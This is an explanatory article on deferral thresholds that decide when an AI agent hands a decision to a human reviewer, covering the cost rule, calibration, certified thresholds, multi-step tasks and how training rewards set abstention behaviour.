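# Who sets the point at which an AI agent hands a decision to a person: thresholds set by operators and escalation trained into the model

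## What a deferral threshold decides, and for whom

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds, removing posts, screening loan applications or editing records. Passing a decision to a person instead of acting alone is called deferral or escalation. An agent that can do either needs a cut-off between the two, usually a level of confidence called the deferral threshold. The agent acts when the estimated probability that it is right reaches this threshold, and otherwise a person decides.

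Four parties have a stake in where the deferral threshold is set. The developer trains the model. The operator, which EU law calls the deployer, uses the agent for its own purposes, such as a bank screening loan applications. The reviewer receives the deferred cases and is often an employee of the operator with limited time. The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as the loan applicant, who normally has no say over the threshold and may not know it exists. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a developer runs its own agent.

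### The estimate, the threshold and the act

For an AI agent, knowing when to ask involves an estimate of how likely the proposed action is to be right, a threshold that the estimate has to reach, and the act of deferring, in which the agent stops and the case goes into someone's queue. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) bases its account of escalation on separating these three parts. In that account, a language model makes a prediction, estimates the probability p̂ that the prediction is right, and escalates if p̂ is below a threshold τ.

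Faults in the different parts look alike from the outside. An agent that almost never defers may have inflated estimates of its own accuracy, a low threshold, or a broken link to the review queue, and each fault needs a different repair. DiSorbo and Ju found that eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy varied largely independently of their thresholds, so nobody can infer one from the other.

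An estimate is an empirical claim that can be tested against a record of enough cases, but data cannot determine the right threshold until someone has decided how bad an error is compared with a review.

### Coverage, risk and the quality of the estimate

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles without deferring. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

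coverage(τ) = (cases with p̂ ≥ τ) / (all cases)

selective risk(τ) = (wrong cases with p̂ ≥ τ) / (cases with p̂ ≥ τ)

Risk and coverage together make up the operating point. Raising the threshold from low to high traces out a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) treats this curve as the entire performance profile of a classifier that may abstain. Setting the threshold selects a point on the curve, while moving the curve requires a better model or a better confidence estimate.

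A hypothetical agent has 1,000 cases. Its confidence is 0.99 in 500 of them, 0.90 in 300, 0.70 in 150 and 0.50 in the last 50. If these figures are accurate, the agent is right in 99% of the first group, 90% of the second, and so on. With a threshold of 0.75, it handles the first two groups, so coverage is 80% and it makes 5 + 30 = 35 errors. With a threshold of 0.95, it handles only the first group, so coverage drops to 50% and it makes 5 errors.

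The literature calls the accuracy assumed here calibration, meaning that about 90% of the cases with a stated confidence of 0.90 turn out right. Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. The agent is right in 895 of the 1,000 cases, so a score of 0.895 for every case would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.75 would then let every case through and a threshold of 0.95 would let none through. Such a score lacks discrimination, which means it does not rank right cases above wrong ones.

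Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that a better calibrated score can allow far fewer answers to be released without review. They trained a small classifier to read the internal state of a language model with two billion parameters and predict whether the model's answer was correct. They compared it with several alternatives, including Laya, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, which they used without modification. On some 10,700 questions, nearly all of them about a passage supplied with the question, Laya was much better calibrated: the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.07, against 0.22 for the classifier. But when the threshold was strict enough to make the accepted answers 95% accurate, the classifier's scores allowed 62% of all answers to be released without review, while Laya's allowed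 0.2%.

A standard rescaling of the scores, which keeps their order, then cut the classifier's gap from 0.22 to 0.006. This could not have fixed Laya's weakness, which was in the order of its scores.

The classifier reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.53 because its unscaled scores were far too low. Reading 0.53 as slightly better than even odds would have greatly underestimated that accuracy. A threshold's effect depends on the particular score it applies to and on the caseload. When Alves and Vermeersch kept a threshold of 0.5 and moved to six other sets of questions, which the language model answered correctly less often, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. These results come from one small model answering questions, so the effects may differ in size for a large agent that takes actions.

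### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs c_l and an uncaught error costs c_w, the larger of the two. Suppose also that correct actions cost nothing and that reviewers always get the case right. If the agent acts on a case in which it has probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_w. If it defers, the cost is c_l whatever p may be. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p)·c_w, that is, when p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

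The comparison holds for each case separately, so an agent with calibrated estimates minimizes expected cost over the whole caseload by deferring whenever its confidence is below 1 − c_l/c_w. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the currency doesn't matter.

The rule is much older than language models. The reject option, as statisticians call it, is usually credited to Chow (1970), whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* described an optimum rule for rejecting patterns that a recognition system cannot classify safely and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Within months, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule as rejecting whenever the most probable class has a probability below a threshold determined by the relative losses from error and rejection. They also cite a 1957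 paper by Chow on character recognition. DiSorbo and Ju derive the same rule for language-model agents and prove that no other threshold does as well.

The rule sets the threshold at 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if an error costs as much as 4 reviews, and at 0.95 if it costs as much as 20. The results for the 1,000 cases are as follows, with costs in units of one review.

| Policy | Cases handled | Errors | Selective risk | Cost if an error = 4 reviews | Cost if an error = 20 reviews |
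|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 420 | 2,100 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 950 | 80 | 8.4% | 370 | 1,650 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 800 | 35 | 4.4% | 340 | 900 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 520 | 600 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a ratio of 4 the lower threshold wins by 340 to 520, and at a ratio of 20 the higher one wins by 600 to 900. The agent, its estimates and its cases are the same in both columns. (With only four levels of confidence, any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.90 does the same work as 0.75. With a continuous spread of confidence the exact value would matter.)

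Operators can choose a deferral policy without weighing errors against reviews on a common scale, and sometimes they have to, for instance when a review takes staff hours and an error harms a patient. They may cap the error rate and automate as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the share of cases to automate and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as weighing errors against reviews, which is a threshold on the expected error of each case, with a random choice for cases that fall exactly on it.

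Under a 2% cap on selective risk, the agent in the example could handle the 500 safest cases and about 62 chosen by lottery from the 300 at confidence 0.90.

An operator who lets staffing set the threshold still implicitly decides how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. With enough reviewers for 200 of the 1,000 cases, the operator will end up with a threshold between 0.70 and 0.90, which is optimal only if preventing an error is worth between 3.3 and 10 reviews.

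### When the assumptions fail

The rule depends on calibrated estimates. DiSorbo and Ju show that if the estimates are too high by μ, the agent effectively applies a threshold of τ − μ, and that expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. Suppose every confidence in the example rises by 0.10, capped at 1, while the threshold stays at 0.95. The 300 cases in which the agent is right 90% of the time now pass, and the agent makes 35 errors instead of the 5 the operator had planned for.

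An operator that knows of a uniform bias can shift the threshold to compensate, but errors that vary by kind of case are harder to correct. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

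Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a fraction e of the deferred cases wrong, a deferral costs c_l + e·c_w, and the best threshold drops to 1 − c_l/c_w − e. If an error costs as much as 4 reviews and reviewers are wrong one time in ten, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65, so the agent should decide the 150 cases at confidence 0.70 itself.

Deferring more can lower the quality of the result. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested an agent in which a fast decision model handled the steps it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger language model, which filled the role a person might. The agent completed 95 of 100 simulated tasks with a confidence threshold of 0.5 but only 88 with a threshold of 0.95, the same number the stronger model completed alone. Chance may explain part of the seven-task gap, but deferral cannot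 help much when the recipient does no better than the agent.

### Whose costs

The formula works with anyone's costs, and the choice of whose losses to include in c_w can matter more than any refinement of the estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the costs of review and error for a content moderation workflow in which a language model judges posts and people check the doubtful ones. They based the cost of a review on the reviewers' time at their hourly rate, and the cost of an error on the projected loss in customer lifetime value when customers leave over uncaught mistakes. On those figures, a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

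With that ratio, the rule above gives a threshold of 0.36, low enough for the system to act on judgements that are more likely wrong than right. (Bachar and colleagues found a threshold near 0.5 when they searched on held-out data with a cost function that weights errors more heavily.) The calculation counts the harm to someone whose post is wrongly removed only if a customer leaves over it. The paper also reports that other cost ratios did not change how the compared methods ranked. The number of errors that get through still depends on the ratio, though.

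Suppose the 1,000 cases are loan applications, and a wrong refusal loses the bank business worth 4 reviews and the applicant the equivalent of a further 16. If the bank counts only its own loss, it picks a threshold of 0.75 and makes 35 errors. If it also counted the applicant's loss, it would pick 0.95 and make 5. Both calculations are correct. The higher threshold also makes more applicants wait for a reviewer, 500 instead of 200, and a full accounting would add that delay to c_l, which would lower the threshold somewhat.

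### Where the comparison happens, and who can change the number

Arguments over who should set the threshold often merge two questions: where the estimate is compared with the threshold, and who can change the threshold. The comparison can happen outside the acting model (the model that does the task), in a separate component that lets a proposed action through or defers it. This component is called a gate, or a rejector in the technical literature. The comparison can also happen inside the acting model, as a disposition that training left in the weights.

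*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a deferral threshold can change who decides a case. It describes a family of models that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In its example, a parcel has arrived damaged, and the model gives a probability of 0.64 to refunding, 0.21 to replacing, 0.11 to escalating and 0.04 to asking for more information. An application that takes the most probable option pays the refund. In that case, the model's training has determined that no person sees the case, because escalating was an option and the model gave it a lower probability. An application that also requires a confidence of 0.75 sends the same case, with the same model output, to a person. Allahyar and colleagues similarly distinguish deferral, which the caller applies after the model has run and with any threshold, from "I don't know", an option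 the model learns when to choose during training. An application can use both.

The operator often controls a gate outside the model, and the developer controls a disposition trained into it. But a gate can be outside the model without being under the operator's control. A developer that sells access to an agent over a network can run the gate on its own servers and keep control of the threshold. An explicit number then governs the operator's cases, but the operator can't change it.

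The reverse happens with open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published. DiSorbo and Ju, who work at two business schools, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations of expected cost and changed an escalation habit left by its developer's training. An operator with the same skills and a suitable licence could do the same.

An operator that sets the threshold may still have few good options. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier needs the language model's internal states, which developers of closed models do not expose. At 95% accuracy, the classifier released 62% of the answers, while the best substitute that worked from text alone released 23%. An operator limited to the substitute can still choose any threshold, but only on a much worse risk-coverage curve.

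## An explicit threshold in a separate gate

A gate uses a threshold to decide whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead or goes to a person for review. The agent writes its proposal in a fixed form, such as "refund 40 euros on order 1182", but cannot make the payment itself. A second component, the scorer, reads the case and the proposal and returns a number, usually an estimate of the probability that the proposal is right. The gate compares this score with the threshold, which is stored in a configuration file or a database. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate passes the proposal to the payment system. Otherwise the case joins a reviewer's queue.

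The threshold is ordinary data, so anyone with permission can raise it from 0.80 to 0.95 without retraining the acting model or the scorer, and the new value applies to the next case. An operator that has kept scores and knows the right answers for a sample of past cases can also work out, before switching, how the new value would have performed last month.

All of this depends on the gate being the agent's only route to the action. If the agent also has a password for the payment system, the threshold applies only to refunds that go through the gate.

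### Decision models as scorers

The scorer can be a small classifier, like the one Alves and Vermeersch trained, or a calculation on the probabilities the acting model gave to its own words. It can also be the acting model's own statement of confidence, which has problems that a later section discusses. Since September 2026, operators have also been able to use decision models such as GLiDE, which return probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI introduced one called Jev in mid-September, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had their own by November.

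GLiDE reads the context, the question and the possible answers together, and its last layer scores each answer. A standard formula (the softmax) turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This takes one pass through the network, whereas an ordinary language model needs a pass for each word or part of a word it writes. Allahyar and colleagues report a median time of 93 milliseconds for a version with about 27 billion parameters, fast enough to check every action an agent takes.

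They also trained GLiDE to match the probabilities of several teacher models, one of which had reasoned at length before answering. A teacher's probabilities show how plausible each answer is, while a label gives only the correct one. Allahyar and colleagues credit this extra information for GLiDE's calibration.

With no threshold, GLiDE answered 81.5% of a sample of leaderboard questions correctly. An application that set a threshold of 0.8 would keep 67.9% of the answers, and 95.0% of those would be correct. At 0.9, it would keep 56.0%, and 97.4% of those would be correct.

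The learned "I don't know" option is harder to adjust. For knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues built the training targets from the model's correctness and confidence at the start of the final training stage, so that it would learn to abstain when its knowledge was limited. An operator can remove the option from the list, but changing how readily the model picks it requires more training.

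Developers advertise decision models' probabilities as calibrated, but calibration measured on one set of cases may not hold on others. GLiDE's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.0 percentage points on a sample from the leaderboard's maintainers, which is better evidence than a developer's own test. The gap was 1.8 points on language tasks but 7.5 on knowledge tasks, and two of the smaller GLiDE models had overall gaps of 6.6 and 7.6 points.

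Jev varied much more. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested it and several competitors on six datasets ("System One" is TypeSafe AI's name for this kind of model). Jev's average gap was 3.4 points when it judged whether prompts were harmful but 29 points when it judged whether scientific documents were relevant to a query, so an operator who had seen only the first figure could not have predicted the second.

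Reordering the answer options can change the probabilities GLiDE gives them. Its design doesn't prevent this, and shuffling the options during training only reduces the effect. A gate should therefore always list the options in the same order, or a case near the threshold may pass or fail because of how they were ordered.

The other property affects gates that depend on several questions about one action, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund, whether the amount is right and whether the account is the customer's. GLiDE answers each question separately and gives no probability that all three answers are right. If each answer has a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all three are right could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, but a gate that compares each probability with a threshold of 0.95 would pass the case.

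### A threshold from costs or from a budget

A gate can apply the threshold from the cost rule directly. The rule assumes calibrated scores but still works with some miscalibration, because a wrong score does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If cases that score 0.70 are right only 60% of the time, a gate with a threshold of 0.95 defers them at either value. The operator therefore needs to check whether cases scoring near 0.95 are right about 95% of the time.

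An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can set the threshold based on how many escalations they can handle. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReDAct* for an agent that works through tasks step by step. A cheap language model chooses each action, and when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a more expensive model chooses instead. No person is involved, but the budget would work the same way for a review team. The best uncertainty measure was perplexity, which here is higher when the cheap model assigns lower probability, on average, to the words of its own action.

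To set the threshold, they let the cheap model run alone through 100 episodes, each a whole task from start to finish, and recorded its uncertainty at every step. They then tried each recorded value as a threshold and kept the one that would have brought the average closest to five deferrals per episode. One such set of episodes contained 2,411 steps, so five deferrals per episode meant deferring on roughly the most uncertain fifth of steps.

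On 400 simulated household tasks, an agent that used the cheaper Qwen3-80B and deferred to the more expensive GPT-5.2 based on uncertainty completed 81%. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78%, Qwen3-80B alone 68%, and random deferral with the same budget 77%. Most of the improvement over Qwen3-80B therefore came from consulting a stronger model at all, and the remaining four points are not much larger than the statistical noise. On a second set of tasks, in a grid world, uncertainty-based deferral reached 95%, compared with 93% for random deferral and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone.

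A budget of this kind sets the expected workload, but the error rate depends on the quality of the scores. The actual workload can also differ from the expected one. If next month's cases are harder, more of them will fall below the same threshold, and the queue will grow until someone lowers the threshold.

### A threshold with a certificate

Some operators need to promise a limit on errors, for example that at most 5% of the actions taken without review will be wrong. They could collect past cases with known answers and choose the threshold that automates the most cases while keeping the observed error rate under 5%. But the observed rate depends partly on chance, and this method favours thresholds whose observed rate happened to be low, so the true rate may be above 5%.

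Messoudi and Mansar address both parts of this problem with Learn Then Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues. The operator first chooses a risk budget, here 5%, and an error level, here 10%. The error level is the accepted probability of certifying a threshold whose risk exceeds the budget.

Suppose that at some threshold the gate would have automated 200 of the collected cases, and that 5 of these were wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the probability of seeing 5 errors or fewer would be

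p = Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(200, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(200 − k) ≈ 0.06,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. Any higher true rate would make such a good result even less likely. Since 0.06 is below the error level of 0.10, the threshold passes.

With 6 errors in 200 cases, p is about 0.12 and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 3%. With a sample this small, the observed rate must be well below the 5% limit to pass. With 1,000 automated cases, up to 40 errors, or 4%, would pass. A threshold that automates fewer than 45 of the collected cases cannot pass at a 5% limit even with no errors, and at a 1% limit the minimum rises to 230 cases.

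This test covers one threshold. An operator who tried 200 thresholds would get 200 chances of a lucky pass. Learn Then Test avoids this by fixing the order of the tests before anyone looks at the cases. Here it tests thresholds from strictest to most lenient, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. The procedure can certify a threshold that breaks the budget only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, and the probability of that is at most 10%, however long the list is.

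The method does not require calibrated scores. It treats the score only as a way of ordering cases, and counts the errors itself.

### How certified thresholds performed

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold on six datasets. Two covered harmful prompts, two covered the relevance of documents to a query, one covered prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), and one covered records of agents acting unsafely. They used seven or eight scorers per dataset, for 47 scorer-dataset pairs, and tested each pair at six risk budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. They chose thresholds on one set of cases and measured errors on another.

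These tests involved no human reviewers. When the system was unsure, it took a cautious default action, blocking the prompt or keeping the document. The controlled risk was the share of errors among the other cases, such as the share of harmful prompts among those let through. Sending the uncertain cases to a reviewer instead would not change that share, so the results also apply to a gate that queues those cases for a person.

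The simplest method set the threshold equal to the budget, so with a budget of 5% it let a prompt through if the score put the probability of harm below 5%. With perfectly calibrated scores, this method could exceed the budget only by chance in the test sample. The second method chose the threshold that looked best on the collected cases, and the third was Learn Then Test.

| Method | Settings with a measurable error rate | Over budget | Average excess | Largest excess |
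|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the budget | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Best threshold on the collected cases | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The two uncertified methods failed in different ways. Choosing the best threshold on the collected cases exceeded the error budget about half the time, as expected of a rule that goes right up to the limit, but usually by little. Trusting the scores exceeded the budget less often, but sometimes by a wide margin. With one scorer and a budget of 5%, more than three quarters of the cases let through were errors.

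Certification went over budget much less often, partly because it often produced no threshold. It found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, and with the 5% budget it found one for only 10 of the 47 pairs. The settings where it found none include many of the hardest, on which the other methods did worst. The gap between its 7.8% rate and the others' 42% and 52% therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of certification in settings where all three methods produce a threshold. But even as a share of all 282 settings, certification went over budget in about 4%, compared with about 37% and 38% for the others.

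A certificate can also justify a more lenient threshold. For Jev on one of the harmful-prompt datasets, with a 15% budget, the first method, which trusts the scores, let through 69% of the harmless prompts, and only 3.3% of what passed was harmful. The threshold from Learn Then Test let through 97% of the harmless prompts, and 12.8% of what passed was harmful, which was still within the budget.

### What the certificate assumes

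The guarantee holds if future cases come from the same population as the collected ones and are drawn independently. Neither condition can be relied on for long. People who write prompt injections look for wording that passes the gate, and customers may learn which refund requests go through without review. Messoudi and Mansar note that their tests don't establish how the thresholds would perform under such changes, and that controlling risk would then require periodic recalibration or methods that adapt.

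The scorer also has to stay the same. If its developer updates it, the old threshold applies to new scores and the certificate lapses, whether or not the operator knows.

Recalibration needs fresh cases with known answers, but reviewers provide answers only for cases below the threshold. The certificate covers the cases above it, which nobody reviews, so the operator also has to send reviewers a random sample of those. To certify an error rate of at most 5%, each sample would need at least 45 cases, even if none contained errors.

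The budget applies to the average error rate over all automated cases, so a bank could stay within 5% overall while the error rate among one group of applicants was 15%. Messoudi and Mansar warn that overall figures do not establish equal error rates across demographic groups or topics. An operator that wants a limit for each group has to test each one separately, with enough cases in each.

### What no threshold can repair

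If the scores rank cases badly, there may be no acceptable point on the risk-coverage curve. The ranking can be too weak even when the usual measure of ranking quality is excellent.

In Messoudi and Mansar's prompt-injection data, for example, Jev scored a random attack higher than a random harmless input 94.7% of the time. This measure, called the AUROC, is 50% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect ranking. With a 5% budget, the certified threshold let through only 30% of the harmless inputs. The test set had 1,050 inputs, half of them attacks, so the gate would have passed about 163 and stopped about 887, including about 370 harmless ones. If people had to review every stopped input, they would review 84% of the traffic.

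A much simpler scorer did far better on the same inputs. It was a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on top of a language model's numerical representation of the text, and Messoudi and Mansar had fitted it to 2,000 examples from the same dataset. It ranked the attack higher 99.6% of the time, and its certified threshold let through 97% of the harmless inputs. The operator would have had to review about half of the traffic, nearly all of it actual attacks. The five points of AUROC between the two scorers made the difference between a usable gate and one that hardly automates anything. (The comparison favours the logistic regression, since Jev had no training on this dataset.)

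Training can improve a weak scorer quickly. Messoudi and Mansar trained a small open model for 37 minutes on one consumer graphics card, using about 10,000 examples drawn mostly from the same sources as their test cases. Learn Then Test could certify a threshold for the model in 13 of 36 settings before training and in 31 afterwards.

Scores that take only a few values cause a different problem. Suppose a scorer sorts cases into four levels, with 40% of the cases in the top level, and 8% of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that still automates any cases then gives an error rate of 8%, so the only way to meet a 5% target is to review everything. Automating a random part of the top level would not help, because the error rate would still be 8%. The operator also can't adjust coverage gradually when staffing changes, since it jumps from 40% to whatever the next level brings.

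The worst cases for a gate are wrong answers with high scores. On the leaderboard sample, 0.72% of all GLiDE's answers and 2.65% of all Jev's were wrong and had a confidence of at least 0.95. At these rates, a threshold of 0.95 would let through 72 errors from GLiDE and 265 from Jev for every 10,000 decisions each makes.

Such errors can also reduce escalations, which an operator who watches only the length of the queue may mistake for an improvement. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) simulated an agent that hands over to a stronger model when its estimated chance of success falls too low, and made a growing share of the failures look exactly like successes to the scorer. When that share reached 30%, accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%.

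### When several thresholds beat one

Some agents need more than one threshold. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest-cost policy for passing doubtful cases from a cheap model to an expensive one while meeting a performance target. The best policy uses a single threshold when the cheap model writes free text, but a separate threshold for each class when it sorts cases into classes.

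A loan-screening agent may need a higher confidence threshold for refusals than for approvals. Suppose that at a stated confidence of 0.90, its approvals are right 95% of the time and its refusals 80% of the time. A single threshold of 0.90 would let through too many bad refusals, and one high enough to stop them would also send sound approvals to reviewers.

Another reason to have several thresholds is that some mistakes are worse than others. Refunding 10 euros by mistake costs less than refunding 1,000, and an operator may be able to correct a wrong address in seconds but not recover a deleted record. The cost rule therefore gives a different threshold for each kind of action, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, and a gate can store these thresholds in a table with one row per kind of action.

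Every additional threshold needs its own evidence. Certifying four thresholds on a 5% budget takes at least 180 labelled cases, and more if any of those cases are errors. If each certificate has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong can be as high as 40%. An operator with little data may do better with one well-tested threshold than with ten guessed ones.

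Charalampakos and colleagues also examined what happens when the recipient of the deferred cases makes mistakes. Raising the threshold a little then hands over the cases just above the old threshold, which lowers the overall error rate only if the agent gets these cases wrong more often than the recipient does. The overall rate can fall, rise and fall again as the threshold goes up, so the thresholds that meet the target may lie in separate ranges, with values that miss it in between. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold higher than one that worked will also work. They prove that the lowest threshold that meets the target is the best one, because more deferral always costs more.

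### Tasks of many steps

Each case so far has involved a single decision. An agent that books a trip or cleans up a customer database may take dozens of actions, and a small risk per action adds up. If 1% of the actions that pass the gate are wrong, errors are independent and any error spoils the task, then 18% of tasks with 20 actions fail, and almost 40% of tasks with 50. To keep failures to 5% over 20 actions, the operator would need an error rate of about 0.26% per action. Certifying a rate of 0.25% with Learn Then Test would take 920 automated actions with no errors.

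Interruptions also add up over a task. If the gate defers one action in ten, a task with 20 actions stops for a reviewer twice on average, and only 12% of such tasks finish without review. Coverage of 90% per action is therefore too low for an operator who wants the agent to complete most tasks of this length alone.

The failure figures are too high where the agent can recover from a mistake. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the 2,411 steps from their calibration episodes, and it labelled 856 of them incorrect. If each incorrect step had caused its episode to fail, almost no episode could have succeeded, yet Qwen3-80B alone completed about two thirds of the test tasks. In a typical incorrect step, the agent went in circles or revisited a room, which wastes time but does no lasting damage. The compounding calculation fits actions that are hard to undo, like payments and deletions,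 much better.

Steps within one task are also not independent, so 1,000 steps from 50 tasks give the operator less evidence than 1,000 separate cases would. The operator can instead treat each task as one case. It runs the agent and its gate on complete tasks, counts a task as an error if anything went wrong that a reviewer didn't catch, and applies the test to those counts. With a 5% error budget, it would need at least 45 tasks, which may be easier to collect than 920 flawless actions.

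Whole tasks are also the better unit because a deferral changes what the agent encounters next. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold using runs in which the cheap model worked alone. Once the expensive model took over some steps, the agent reached different situations, where the cheap model's uncertainty also differed, so the number of deferrals drifted from the planned five per episode. They describe the effect as small in their tests and suggest removing it by running the agent with deferral switched on and adjusting the threshold until the average number of deferrals matches the target.

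An operator can test a new threshold for single decisions by applying it to last month's scores. But for long tasks, old records don't show what would have happened after a deferral that never took place, so the operator needs new runs to get a trustworthy answer.

Deferrals may also come late. On the household tasks, they clustered towards the end of the episodes, which Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute to the cheap model becoming more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path. In a deployment, a human reviewer might not see the case until the agent had taken several bad actions. Part of the difficulty is that the uncertainty scores were weak, with a wrong step scoring higher than a right one in about 70% of comparisons.

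Even with perfect estimates, the best threshold can change during a task. Shaikh analyses an agent that, after each step, estimates its chance of eventually succeeding and then either continues or hands over to a stronger model. He proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the evidence, it is best to hand over when the estimate is at or below a threshold, and that this threshold generally differs from step to step. Handing over early avoids the agent's remaining steps, but waiting provides more evidence about whether it needs help.

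In his main simulation, a task had 40 steps. A wrong answer cost 1, a handover 0.15 and each further step 0.002, and the stronger model that received handovers was right 90% of the time. The best threshold at the last step was 0.75, which is what the cost rule gives for a recipient with that accuracy. At earlier steps it was only 0.02 to 0.08, because looking at the evidence again cost so little. When he raised the cost of a step to 0.02, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, meaning the agent should hand over almost regardless of its estimate. The threshold then fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose to about 0.30 at step 39.

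Varying the threshold brought little practical gain. The best varying threshold reached 96.0% accuracy, and a well-chosen constant one reached 95.8% with the same amount of compute. Another schedule that looked plausible reached only 93.4% and used more compute, because it compared handing over now only with finishing the task alone and ignored the option of waiting a little.

Shaikh also tested two real models on 257 programming tasks, but only with a constant threshold. The estimate of success was hardly better than chance at the beginning of an answer and reached an AUROC of 0.76 by the end, so an early handover rests on much weaker evidence than a late one.

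His steps were fragments of a single written answer, where continuing uses only computing time, but an agent's step can be a payment or a deletion. The early thresholds in his simulation can be very low because little is lost by waiting. If an agent's first action is to delete a record, waiting could do much more harm, so that action needs a threshold based on how much harm a wrong deletion would do.

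## A threshold left in the weights by training

A model that can choose between acting and deferring has a threshold even without a gate around it. The threshold is the confidence level above which training has made the model more likely to act than to defer. No configuration file contains this value, so an operator can't look it up or edit it. Most research on how training sets the threshold uses question answering, where the model abstains by writing "I don't know" instead of handing a case to a person.

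### How a reward sets the threshold

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. If the model has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

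Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always answer.

This is the cost rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so a developer who sets λ decides that an error is as bad as 1 + λ abstentions. With λ = 1, an error is as bad as 2 abstentions, so a bank for which an error costs as much as 20 reviews would need a model trained with λ = 19.

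The threshold can also be seen in a single training step. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each, and makes the above-average responses more likely. Suppose a group of eight has 4 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 2 abstentions. With λ = 1 the average is 0.25, so the abstentions, which score 0, are below average and become less likely. With λ = 9 the average is −1.75, so the abstentions become more likely. The results differ because two thirds of the attempted answers were right, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for λ = 1 but below the threshold of 0.9 for λ = 9.

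Many groups give no such signal. If a group has only wrong answers and abstentions, training favours the abstentions whatever the size of the penalty. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in the group, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect how strongly it favours them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare and became rarer during training. The paper studied models that must follow a different target in each prompt, but the arithmetic is the same for a single fixed penalty. The formula gives the threshold of an ideally trained model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right, and a real model can end up with a different one.

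### Models trained with a chosen penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. After training, the share of test questions it answered wrongly fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and the share on which it abstained rose from about 8% to 24%.

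They also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention scores *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ), which gives the second column below.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, measured by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score gives abstentions no value. For an operator who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model in the last row would score higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. A developer who releases only the middle model has chosen between the two models for the operator.

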